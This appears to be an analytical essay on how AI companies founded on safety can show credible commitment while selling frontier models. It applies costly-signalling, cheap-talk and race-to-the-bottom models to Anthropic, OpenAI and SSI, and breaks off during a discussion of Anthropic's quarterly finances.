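# Whether AI Companies Founded on Safety Can Show That They Are Responsible While Selling Frontier Models

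## Why companies that fear AI build and sell it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability when it is built. The best known are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google DeepMind's Gemini, which the companies sell to people who use them to write, program and do research. Leaders of these companies have warned for years that the technology could go catastrophically wrong, and they have kept warning as sales have grown. In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic told those investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A month later OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked AI companies to agree on limits to how smart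 superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may get, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Anthropic is the clearest example of a safety-focused company, meaning one that gives reducing AI's dangers as a main reason it exists. OpenAI began as one too. Google DeepMind started as an independent London company, but Google has owned it since 2014 and can fund it from its other businesses. To a newcomer, it looks odd that people who fear AI would build and sell it. The founders' answer depends heavily on how much a frontier model costs.

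### What a frontier model costs

Developers train a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it on specialised chips, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the data well. In 2019 several researchers who later helped to found Anthropic worked out "scaling laws", which describe the regular way a model improves as its makers add computation and data. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the same team went on to lead the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, and the computation used to train the largest models was growing about tenfold a year.

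At that rate, a developer that kept its computation fixed for two years would end up using a hundredth as much as the leaders. Staying at the frontier therefore means repeatedly raising more money than donors give. OpenAI's first donors pledged $1 billion in 2015. By the time of its prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, according to AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), and had promised to buy roughly $800 billion worth of computing.

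Investors who put in such sums expect a return, so the companies eventually have to sell products. Sales also pay for research directly. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic still held $131 billion of what it had raised and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. That suggests customers, more than investors, have been paying its operating costs.

### OpenAI and the people who left it

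OpenAI's founders announced it as a nonprofit research company in December 2015, and OpenAI (2015) described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its backers included Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business. They pledged $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) presented the venture as a rare practical response to worry about superintelligent machines.

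OpenAI kept to this budget for a little over three years. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it had decided to grow much faster than planned and would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. It set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could take out at most 100 times their stake, or $1 billion on an investment of $10 million. Anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI then had about 100 employees and no products. It said it could do the most good by working only on new technology, and that it hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do).

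OpenAI began selling access to its models in 2020 and released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In October 2025 it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees said the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some said personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research instead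 of releasing it. Within about a year it was deploying Claude, on the grounds that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. It went public in November 2026 and was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, but its value has since fallen towards $1 trillion.

### A company with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, took a different approach. He had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. In June 2024, he announced a company called Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). SSI says it has "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, and a business model that protects its work from short-term commercial pressure.

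SSI was able to raise money without a product. By July 2026 it had raised more than $7 billion at a valuation of $32 billion without releasing a notable model or research paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). That month the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest, in a deal that gives SSI roughly ten times its previous computing power. Gross had left for Meta a year earlier.

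SSI has become less committed to its plan to go straight to superintelligence. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever in November 2025 whether that was still the plan, he said "Maybe." Sutskever still saw the appeal of staying out of the market's "rat race", which he said forces difficult trade-offs on everyone in it. He also said that companies with products use much of their computing power to serve customers and much of their research effort on product features. But he had come to think that people cannot grasp what powerful AI means until they see it at work, which is a reason to release it in stages. Asked how SSI would make money, he said the answer would reveal itself.

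In late August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, and that one of them, Gavin Baker, expected a first model within days. No report of a launch appears to have followed by early December. The claim of investor pressure is second-hand, and Sutskever's stated reasons for changing course have nothing to do with revenue. But even without customers, SSI has to account to its investors for the large sums they have put in. It also never proposed to go slowly, since its founding statement promises to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

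### The founders' argument

The case for building and selling frontier models can be set out in a few lines.

1. Frontier AI will arrive whether or not any one careful company takes part.
2. A careful company at the frontier makes the outcome better than it would otherwise be.
3. Staying at the frontier takes revenue.
4. So a careful company should build frontier models and sell them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends the opening premise by arguing that a halt or pause in AI development is infeasible. He also thinks it undesirable, because AI promises great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The premise concerns only what happens if one company abstains. It leaves open whether companies and governments could slow down together, which Amodei now wants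 them to do.

Anthropic has given two different reasons for the second premise. In 2023 it stressed research, arguing that some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how their methods hold up as models grow. It also expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of it. These arguments show that safety researchers need access to frontier models, but not that they need to sell them, or even to own them unless no other developer would give them access.

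The other reason is influence, which does more to justify the business. Amodei holds that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build the technology. A company that builds carefully can publish safety techniques for others to adopt and inform the public about risks. Its good conduct can also attract talented people, leading rivals to copy that conduct to compete for them. He calls this process a "Race to the Top" and concedes that it works less well for a company that is not in the lead. Revenue does matter here, because a company that cannot pay for the next model will not lead for long.

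### The case against one more competitor

Critics reply that even a careful company adds competition, which makes the others hurry. Anthropic acknowledges the danger. In 2023 it wrote of a "difficult trade-off" between safety work that speeds up dangerous technology and caution that leaves safety researchers far behind the frontier. Three years later Amodei wrote more bluntly that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He nonetheless believes Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy despite many mistakes, though as chief executive he is judging his own company.

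Others read the record differently. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would not push the frontier, and then pushed it. It advises prospective employees to treat Anthropic as an ordinary frontier developer in a race. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler was reporting opinions, which are easy to offer on either side, but these come from a field whose members were among Anthropic's closest allies for most of the company's history.

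The companies' founding stories partly support the critics. In 2015 OpenAI's founders argued that the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for all above its own interest. Anthropic's founders thought much the same, but did not think OpenAI was that institution. Sutskever then left OpenAI to start a third company. Anyone who trusts themselves more than the current leaders can use this argument, and each time someone acts on it the field gains a competitor. OpenAI recognised the problem in 2019, when it said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a race that would make it hard to put safety first. None of the three companies has merged with another.

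The two sides disagree about what would have happened without Anthropic, which nobody can observe: how much later dangerous capabilities would have arrived, and how much worse other developers' safety practices would have been. If the frontier would have moved about as fast anyway, a modest improvement in everyone's practices is enough to justify the company, but if Anthropic brought dangerous capabilities forward by a year or two, it needs a much larger benefit to offset that.

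### Self-regulation and the outsider's problem

Having decided to build AI, the founders proposed rules for themselves. Anthropic said in 2023 that it planned to commit publicly to develop models past a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. This is self-regulation, in which a company or an industry sets itself rules that no law requires. Self-regulation is attractive in AI because the field moves faster than legislatures and a few companies hold most of the technical knowledge, but those who write the rules can usually change them. Amodei's November 2026 essay sets out principles for legislation and presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards them.

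Until such laws pass, outsiders have to decide how much to trust the voluntary rules. A company whose leaders would give up much of its revenue to avoid a disaster can publish the same policy as one whose leaders would not, but who have noticed that a reputation for safety is good for business. Amodei reports that responsible practices drew many of Anthropic's hires to the company, and that customers and the press sometimes respond well to them too. If so, a company that values safety only for its business benefits also has good reason to present itself as Anthropic does.

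In *Anthropic*, a critical note on the 2023 essay, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak complained that the essay did not discuss anyone's incentives. He argued that the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that a claim that they would resist it needed extended justification.

Warnings of catastrophe do not prove that a company is deeply concerned either. Companies that sell shares in the United States must disclose serious risks to investors, so a prospectus that mentions extinction might reflect deep concern or only careful lawyers. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic may have been reassuring investors about a sacrifice it fully intends to make, or it may intend to make a smaller one, and the text is consistent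 with both.

### Sincerity, resolve and competence

Anyone who calls a company responsible is claiming, at least, that it is sincere, that it will keep its word under pressure, and that its safeguards are good enough.

Whether a company's leaders are sincere about safety doesn't settle whether the company will keep its promises. OpenAI's early statements don't show that its founders were lying in 2015 when they said they could do without financial returns. They seem to have misjudged what the work would cost, and they changed the plan when the cost became clear. People can sincerely make a promise and still drop it once it becomes expensive enough. A company whose leaders care little about safety may also keep a promise because a contract binds them, or because their best engineers would otherwise leave.

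Whether a company's safeguards are adequate is a separate and largely technical question. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably. If that is still true when such systems arrive, a company could be sincere, keep every promise, and still release a model that does terrible harm. Outsiders can look for evidence of a company's motives in what it gives up, and of its resolve in what it did the last time a promise became hard to keep, but finding out whether a safeguard works requires someone to try to break it.

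## When a promise or an act tells outsiders something

Outsiders judging an AI company face the same problem as an employer hiring a stranger. The employer cannot see how well an applicant will work, and every applicant has a reason to promise good work. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed when an employer can still learn something from what applicants have done. He studied signals, which are observable acts or statements from which outsiders infer something they cannot see. His reasoning applies to companies with little change.

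### Spence's condition

Spence imagined two kinds of worker, one whose work is worth 1 to the employer and one whose work is worth 2. Any worker can buy education, which in this example teaches nothing useful for the job. The more productive workers get through it more easily, so an amount y costs them y/2 in money and effort, while it costs the others y. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone who has at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else.

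Reaching the threshold y* therefore raises a worker's wage by 1. Better workers will reach it if y*/2 is less than 1, and weaker workers won't if y* is more than 1, so education separates the two groups whenever y* is between 1 and 2. If y* is 1.5, a better worker gives up 0.75 for the raise, while a weaker one would have to give up 1.5. The employer's guess that educated workers are better is then correct, even though education did not make them better.

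The same reasoning applies to a company that wants people to think it responsible. Call a company an opportunist if it wants that reputation but would not put safety first when doing so became expensive. An act separates responsible companies from opportunists when

*cost to a responsible company < benefit of being believed < cost to an opportunist.*

An act that meets this condition is a costly signal. To take invented figures, suppose a reputation for responsibility is worth $100 million in customers, recruits and regulators' goodwill, and a company could earn it by holding back every model that fails a demanding safety test. This would cost a responsible company $40 million, because it would have held back most of those models anyway. An opportunist would lose $250 million in sales, so only the responsible company will do it.

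Suppose a company could instead spend $90 million on advertisements about safety. The campaign costs both kinds of company the same, and since $90 million is less than $100 million, both will run it. If it cost $110 million, neither would. Outsiders therefore learn nothing from the $90 million campaign, even though it costs more than twice what the responsible company gave up by holding back its models. A large expense is evidence only if it costs one kind of company more than the other.

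Spence also found that a signal can become universal and lose its meaning. If employers assume the worst of anyone without a diploma, and the diploma is easy enough to get, both kinds of worker will get one. When the two kinds are equally common, this can happen at any threshold below 0.5. Employers then can't use the diploma to tell the two kinds apart. Published safety policies could likewise stop distinguishing companies once every large AI company has one, although a company that refused to publish would still stand out.

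Sometimes there is no suitable signal to send. Spence gave the example of education available only in amounts of one unit or three. One unit is too little to deter weaker workers, and three are not worth it even for better workers. Responsible AI companies may be in a similar position. They need a signal somewhere between publishing a policy, which is very easy, and stopping development altogether, which might put them out of business.

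### How far a signal should move belief

Few signals separate companies perfectly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, gives outsiders a way to weigh the imperfect ones. Suppose an outsider starts with a 30% belief that a company is responsible, and thinks a responsible company would send a certain signal 90% of the time. If opportunists would send it 60% of the time, then after seeing the signal the outsider should believe that the company is responsible with probability

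(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 39%.

If opportunists would send it only 5% of the time, the sum becomes

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.27 / 0.305 ≈ 89%.

Responsible companies behave identically in the two cases, and only the opportunists behave differently. Anyone assessing a good deed therefore has to consider what a worse company would have done in the same position. This is easy to forget because the worse company is hypothetical, and it requires judgement. Two people can agree on everything a company did and still reach estimates of 39% and 89%, because the one with the lower estimate thinks any competent business would have done the same.

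An outsider also learns something when an expected signal does not appear. Their estimate should drop from 30% to about 10% in the first case and to about 4% in the second.

Weak signals can add up. The first signal multiplies the odds that a company is responsible by 1.5 (90% divided by 60%) and the second multiplies them by 18, so about seven weak signals would raise the odds as much as the strong one. But this holds only if the signals are independent, and a speech and a glossy report from the same communications department are closer to one signal than to two.

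### Statements that cost nothing

Much of what companies say about safety is cheap talk, meaning that they can say it as easily when it is false as when it is true, and can drop it without penalty. It can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The receiver can learn more from these reports when the two sides want more similar things.

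For example, suppose the danger of a new model is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A regulator wants to set restrictions equal to the danger. The company knows the danger and wants restrictions 0.1 looser than that. It cannot credibly report an exact figure, because the regulator knows it would gain by understating the danger. But it can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 0.7. If it says "below", the regulator sets restrictions at 0.35, the middle of that range, and if it says "above", at 0.85. A company whose model has a danger of exactly 0.7 would like restrictions of 0.6, which is equally far from both. Companies with safer models therefore prefer to say "below", and companies with more dangerous ones prefer to say "above". If the company wants restrictions looser by 0.25 or more, no such dividing line exists, and the regulator learns nothing from what the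 company says.

AI companies and the public both want to avoid a catastrophe, but they may disagree about how much revenue a company should give up to avoid a small chance of one. Outsiders therefore have more reason to believe a company about whether the technology is dangerous at all than about whether its newest model is safe enough to sell.

Statements that don't bind a company are most misleading when they look like commitments. In January 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, most of the large American cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They said they accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also promised to cooperate with public health authorities and announced a research committee led by a respected scientist.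 In 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that cigarette companies had for decades deceived the public about the dangers of smoking.

The research committee cost the tobacco companies money, but they had reason to pay for it whether or not they meant to put health first, because it reassured smokers and so protected sales. They never said what finding would make them withdraw a product, so outsiders could not tell when they had broken their promise. An AI company's pledge to put safety above profit has the same weakness unless the company says what evidence would make it stop.

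### Four ways of paying

A company that wants people to believe its words can risk or spend something to back them. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways governments do this. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public threat or promise that voters will punish them for backing down from. Or they can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which takes money immediately, whatever happens later. In the equilibria of Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

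Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with distinguishing commitment from signalling, which scholars had often confused. Tied hands change what leaders will want to do when the time comes, while sunk costs only reveal what they already want. A company that doubts its own future resolve therefore needs to tie its hands. If outsiders doubt only its sincerity, sunk costs may be enough.

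In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that Fearon's two kinds of costly signal differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these differences gives four kinds. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied them to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

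| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does keeping the promise change the bill? | Example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: only a sender who breaks the promise pays | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes: a sender who keeps the promise gets some of the cost back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

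Reducible costs are the least familiar. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters during a crisis. The shelters cost money now but would reduce the losses in a war, which makes the threat to fight more believable. To make a promise of restraint believable, the sender must instead recover the cost by holding back. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They suggest, among other measures, escrow, a deposit that the government would lose if it broke its word. An AI company could put up a bond on the same terms.

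Quek also tested which costs people find convincing. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country threatening war over a piece of territory. Each saw one kind of signal, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs made the threat more believable only when they were high, but reducible costs did so even at 2. The experiment measured how ordinary readers judge a threat in a bare scenario, which may be a poor guide to how far anyone should trust a company. Still, it suggests that a company will get little credit for a small sacrifice unless it would recover the money by keeping its word.

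### A comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic

*Decoding Intentions* also compared how OpenAI and Anthropic released their models. With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI published a "system card", a document describing the model's risks and OpenAI's tests for them. Researchers received it well, but Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought it worked less well as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Competitors had hurried to catch up with ChatGPT, and Google had created a "green lane" to speed up product reviews. Anthropic had meanwhile held Claude back until another company released something similar. The brief treated the revenue Anthropic might have lost as an instalment cost that made its safety commitments more credible.

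The brief was right to weigh ChatGPT against the system card. As CSET points out, not all signals are intentional, and a company's most expensive decisions may reveal more about its priorities than its documents do. The evidence behind the praise for Anthropic is weaker, because the explanation of why it waited comes from the company itself, including Amodei's later repetition of it in an interview reported by NDTV. The lost revenue also fits Quek's definition of a sunk cost better, because the delay was over by the time outsiders could judge it.

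Toner published this comparison while she sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Altman reprimanded her in an email and said the paper put OpenAI at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation, according to a New York Times report that Futurism summarised. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, which drew on the same newspaper, reports that he also tried to remove her from the board. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* cites a New Yorker source who said Altman set board members against one another in trying to remove her.

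Axios (2023) described the paper as one source of the tension that preceded Altman's brief removal that November. It was probably not the only one, since Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty in a later interview that Fortune (2024) covered. Altman's worry was reasonable, because criticism from a company's own director could be awkward during a federal investigation. But his reaction also suggests that public judgements of a company's safety record can hurt the company, and tied hands work only if they can.

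### A company rich enough to afford anything

Anthropic or Google may be able to easily afford a donation or a new laboratory that would strain a start-up's budget, whatever their leaders care about. Outsiders learn more when a company gives up something that is scarce even for a rich company, such as a lead over its rivals or control over its own decisions.

An opportunist may also gain more from being believed than a responsible company does. Patell and Guest argue that a state that means to dominate its rivals gains more from reassuring them than a peaceful state does, so it will pay any sunk cost that the peaceful state would pay and bide its time. In the earlier example, both kinds of company valued a good reputation at $100 million. Suppose instead that an opportunist values the trust it wins now at $300 million, because it could use that trust to escape supervision later, when its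 models are far more valuable. It would then accept even the $250 million cost of holding models back, and the signal would fail. A signal therefore works only if the benefit of sending it exceeds the cost for a responsible company but not for an opportunist.

Patell and Guest add that intentions can change after a signal, because new people take charge or because power changes the people who have it. Spence used "signal" for an attribute that an applicant can alter and "index" for a fixed one, such as a person's past record. A company's record is useful because nobody can change it afterwards, but it describes the company as it was. What Anthropic gave up as a small start-up is limited evidence about the much larger company it is now.

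### A promise that may never fall due

Under Fearon's definition, which Quek quotes, a promise that ties one's hands "entails no costs if no challenge materializes". A company can therefore promise to stop under certain conditions simply because it does not expect them to arise.

Suppose a company promises to hold back models that fail a safety test, and keeping that promise would cost an opportunist $250 million. If the chance of a failure is 10%, the expected cost is $25 million. That is well below the $100 million benefit, so the opportunist will promise too. The chance of a failure would have to exceed 40% to deter it.

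An opportunist can also plan to break the promise. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a failed test, and being caught breaking the promise would cost $300 million. If outsiders were certain to notice, the expected cost would be $150 million for planning to break the promise and $125 million for planning to keep it. Both are more than the reputation is worth, so the opportunist would not make the promise. If outsiders had only an even chance of noticing, the expected cost of planning to break it would fall to $75 million, and the opportunist would make the promise intending to cheat.

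A promise is also weaker evidence if the company itself decides whether the conditions have arisen. In early 2026 Anthropic revised its safety framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities. It now promises to delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Outsiders can compare the models that companies have released, but they cannot easily compare unreleased ones, and they cannot see what Anthropic believes. If Anthropic announced that it had lost its lead, they would struggle to tell whether the judgement was honest or just convenient. The exception is defensible, since a company that stops while others catch up may only let them take the lead, but it still makes the promise weaker evidence.

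### A sincere company with weak safeguards

Spence noted that a signal can reveal one ability and not another, because the people who find it easy to send may be better at some jobs but no better at others. A company that gives up a billion dollars for safety has shown that it probably cares about safety, but not that its tests would find a dangerous capability or that its safeguards would hold against a determined attacker. The sacrifice may do harm if people who admire it check the engineering less carefully.

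An act can signal a company's competence only if a less competent company would have more to lose by it. For example, a company could invite hostile experts to attack its safeguards and publish whatever they find. A company with weak defences would expect more embarrassment from this than one with strong defences. But the invitation shows only what the company believes about its defences, and a sincere company may be wrong. The experts' results are much better evidence of how strong the defences are.

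*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. Published test results come close to verifiable disclosure, so the main danger is that a company will release only the flattering ones. It matters a good deal whether the experts chose what to test and whether they needed permission to publish.

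### Four tests

The following questions apply to any promise or sacrifice by an AI company. They are about the company's motives and resolve, but judging the quality of its safeguards requires separate evidence.

1. What did it cost? The answer should include time, market position and freedom of action as well as money, and should be measured against what the company has. A statement that cost nothing may still be true, but outsiders should rely on it only for broad claims.

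2. Would an opportunist have paid? This is the hardest question, because the opportunist's costs and benefits have to be estimated. If customers or recruits reward an act by more than it costs, an opportunist would probably do it too. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises a related question under the name "fakeability": how hard is it to send the signal without doing the thing it stands for?

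3. Can the company reverse it quietly? Money already spent is gone, but Quek warns that a sender may stop paying instalments. A policy that a company can rewrite on its own website binds it less than a contract with someone who would object.

4. Can outsiders see a breach? They need a promise specific enough to break, and someone outside the company with enough access to notice. If a breach would go unnoticed, an opportunist can make the promise as freely as anyone else.

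## How competition wears safety down, and when the market rewards it

How much a company loses by keeping a safety promise depends partly on what its competitors do. A company that delays a model for six months loses little if nobody else has anything similar, but it may lose many customers if a rival launches the same week. The worst outcome is a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety because its rivals do or might, and all of them end up taking more risk than any wanted. Amodei's "Race to the Top" is the opposite case. A few simple models help explain when each is likely.

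### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

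A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are racing, μ and e are both 1, and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Both start with safety at 0.9. A team that drops to 0.89 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, and winning is worth 0.9 to it, so it gains 0.009. It also makes disaster one percentage point more likely in the half of races it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team makes the cut, and its rival reasons the same way. They stop cutting at 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. Each team still wins half the time, as it would have if both had taken full precautions, but half of all races now end in disaster.

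With n teams, each settles on a safety level of μ/(e × n), or on full precautions if this is 1 or more. When μ is 1, the chance of disaster is then as follows:

| Number of teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

If each of the two hostile teams learns its own capability, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, and it stays there if they also learn each other's. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead, so a team that is barely ahead takes almost none. Anthropic's promise to delay only while it has a significant lead follows the same logic. This finding somewhat weakens the case for AI companies being open about their capabilities, but outsiders mostly need to know about their precautions.

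The model also bears on the founders' argument that a careful company at the frontier improves the outcome. Adding a third ordinary team raises the risk from 50% to 67%. If the third team instead commits itself to full precautions, and the other two believe it, the same equations give a safety level of about 0.48 for the other two. The careful team then wins about 4% of races, and the risk is 50%, almost exactly what it would be without that team. With only one rival, the same commitment would cut the risk from 50% to about 12%, because the rival would have less reason to fear losing to a less careful team. So in a crowded race, a careful entrant helps only if it is more capable than the others or can change how they behave.

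The percentages are not forecasts, because they rest on assumptions that don't describe the present market very well. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the race ends when someone wins, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that every precaution slows development. In practice, several companies sell frontier models at once and replace them every few months, a company that comes second can still cause harm, and some safety work makes a model more useful to customers.

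### A race that does not end

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield considered a race with no finishing line, in which companies try to stay ahead of one another. The three were then at OpenAI, and Askell later joined Anthropic. They acknowledged assuming that going first brings at least a moderate advantage, that several companies are close together, and that responsible development takes extra time or money. They also acknowledged that companies which enter a market late often do better than the pioneers, in which case there is less reason to hurry. To study a bad case, they treated companies as caring only about profit, though they didn't believe this and worried that saying it might help to make it true.

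A two-company game shows the problem they had in mind. The payoffs here are invented, with company A's first.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A cuts corners** | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

If B is careful, A gets 8 by cutting corners and 6 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A gets 3 by doing the same and 2 by being careful. A therefore does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and so does B. Both cut corners and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both were careful.

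More trust between the companies would not help here, because a company certain that its rival will be careful still gets 8 by cutting corners and only 6 by being careful. Trust matters once the gain from exploiting a careful rival is smaller. If that gain fell from 8 to 5, perhaps because the rival could catch up quickly, A would want to be careful whenever it thought B more likely than not to be careful too. Askell and colleagues listed five things that make cooperation easier: trust, a large benefit when everyone is careful, a small loss for a company that is careful alone, a small gain for one that cuts corners alone, and a bad result for everyone when nobody is careful.

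Customers, recruits or governments can change the game by rewarding care. If a careful company gets an extra reward of more than 2, it earns more than 8 against a careful rival and more than 4 against one that cuts corners. Both companies will then be careful, because cutting corners would earn them less in either case. If the reward is between 1 and 2, each company wants to be careful only if the other is not, so the likely result is one careful company and one that cuts corners. An observer might conclude that the two have different values, even though each is only doing what earns it more money.

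This assumes that only careful companies get the reward. If a company that cuts corners can collect the same reward by claiming to be careful, every payoff in the table rises by the same amount and both companies cut corners again. If outsiders see through one false claim in four, an honest company's expected advantage is only a quarter of the reward, so the reward must exceed 8, rather than 2, to keep companies from cutting corners.

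Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also profit from getting to market first, do not race to the bottom on safety. They answered that regulation, liability and market forces have already raised the "bottom" to a level that most people accept. A drug company cannot gain much by skipping a trial that the law requires. Very few such laws applied to AI companies in 2019, so more depended on whether reputation alone could keep safety standards up.

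### When a reputation is worth keeping

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) gives the standard account of how reputation can make a firm keep its promises about quality. In their model, a firm promises high quality to customers who can't check it before they buy. The firm can save money by delivering something worse, and it keeps that saving even though customers eventually find out and leave. It will therefore keep its promise only if customers normally pay it a premium over its costs and the total premium it expects to receive over the years is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

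Suppose the premium is 40 a year and the firm discounts future income at 10% a year. An endless stream of 40 a year is worth 40/0.10 = 400 today. If the firm can save 500 by cheating, it will cheat. Only a premium above 50 a year would prevent that. When the price only just covers the cost of good quality, the firm has no premium to lose, so a customer who bargains away the premium may be buying worse quality without knowing it.

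The result depends heavily on the firm's expectations about its premium. If it expects the premium to grow by 5% a year, the stream is worth 800, more than the 500 saved by cheating, so cheating no longer pays. If it expects the premium to last only three years, the stream is worth about 99, and the premium would have to be roughly 201 a year to outweigh the same saving.

Some people in AI expect such a short period, in which AI begins to do most AI research and the leading company may pull decisively ahead. A company that believes this has less reason to worry about what customers will think in ten years, because by then it may not need them or may have lost to a faster rival. The same belief weakens cooperation between rivals. In the two-company game, suppose each company is careful until the other cuts corners, and then cuts corners forever. Cutting corners first gains a company 2 once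 and loses it 3 in every later round, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is below 40%. Askell and colleagues noted that very rapid progress could make a repeated game more like one played only once.

Anthropic thinks such a period may be close. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company told investors in November 2026 that it might "imminently" see "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold in its safety framework. Such a company could still be careful because its leaders fear the technology, or because a disaster would destroy the company too. Klein and Leffler's mechanism works without these motives, but it requires a long future, which is in doubt.

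### The pressure in Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's filings for its share sale show in unusual detail what a safety-focused company stands to lose by slowing down. Revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue rose more than twelvefold in a year, but quarter-on-quarter growth fell from about 144% to about 47%. An operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million.

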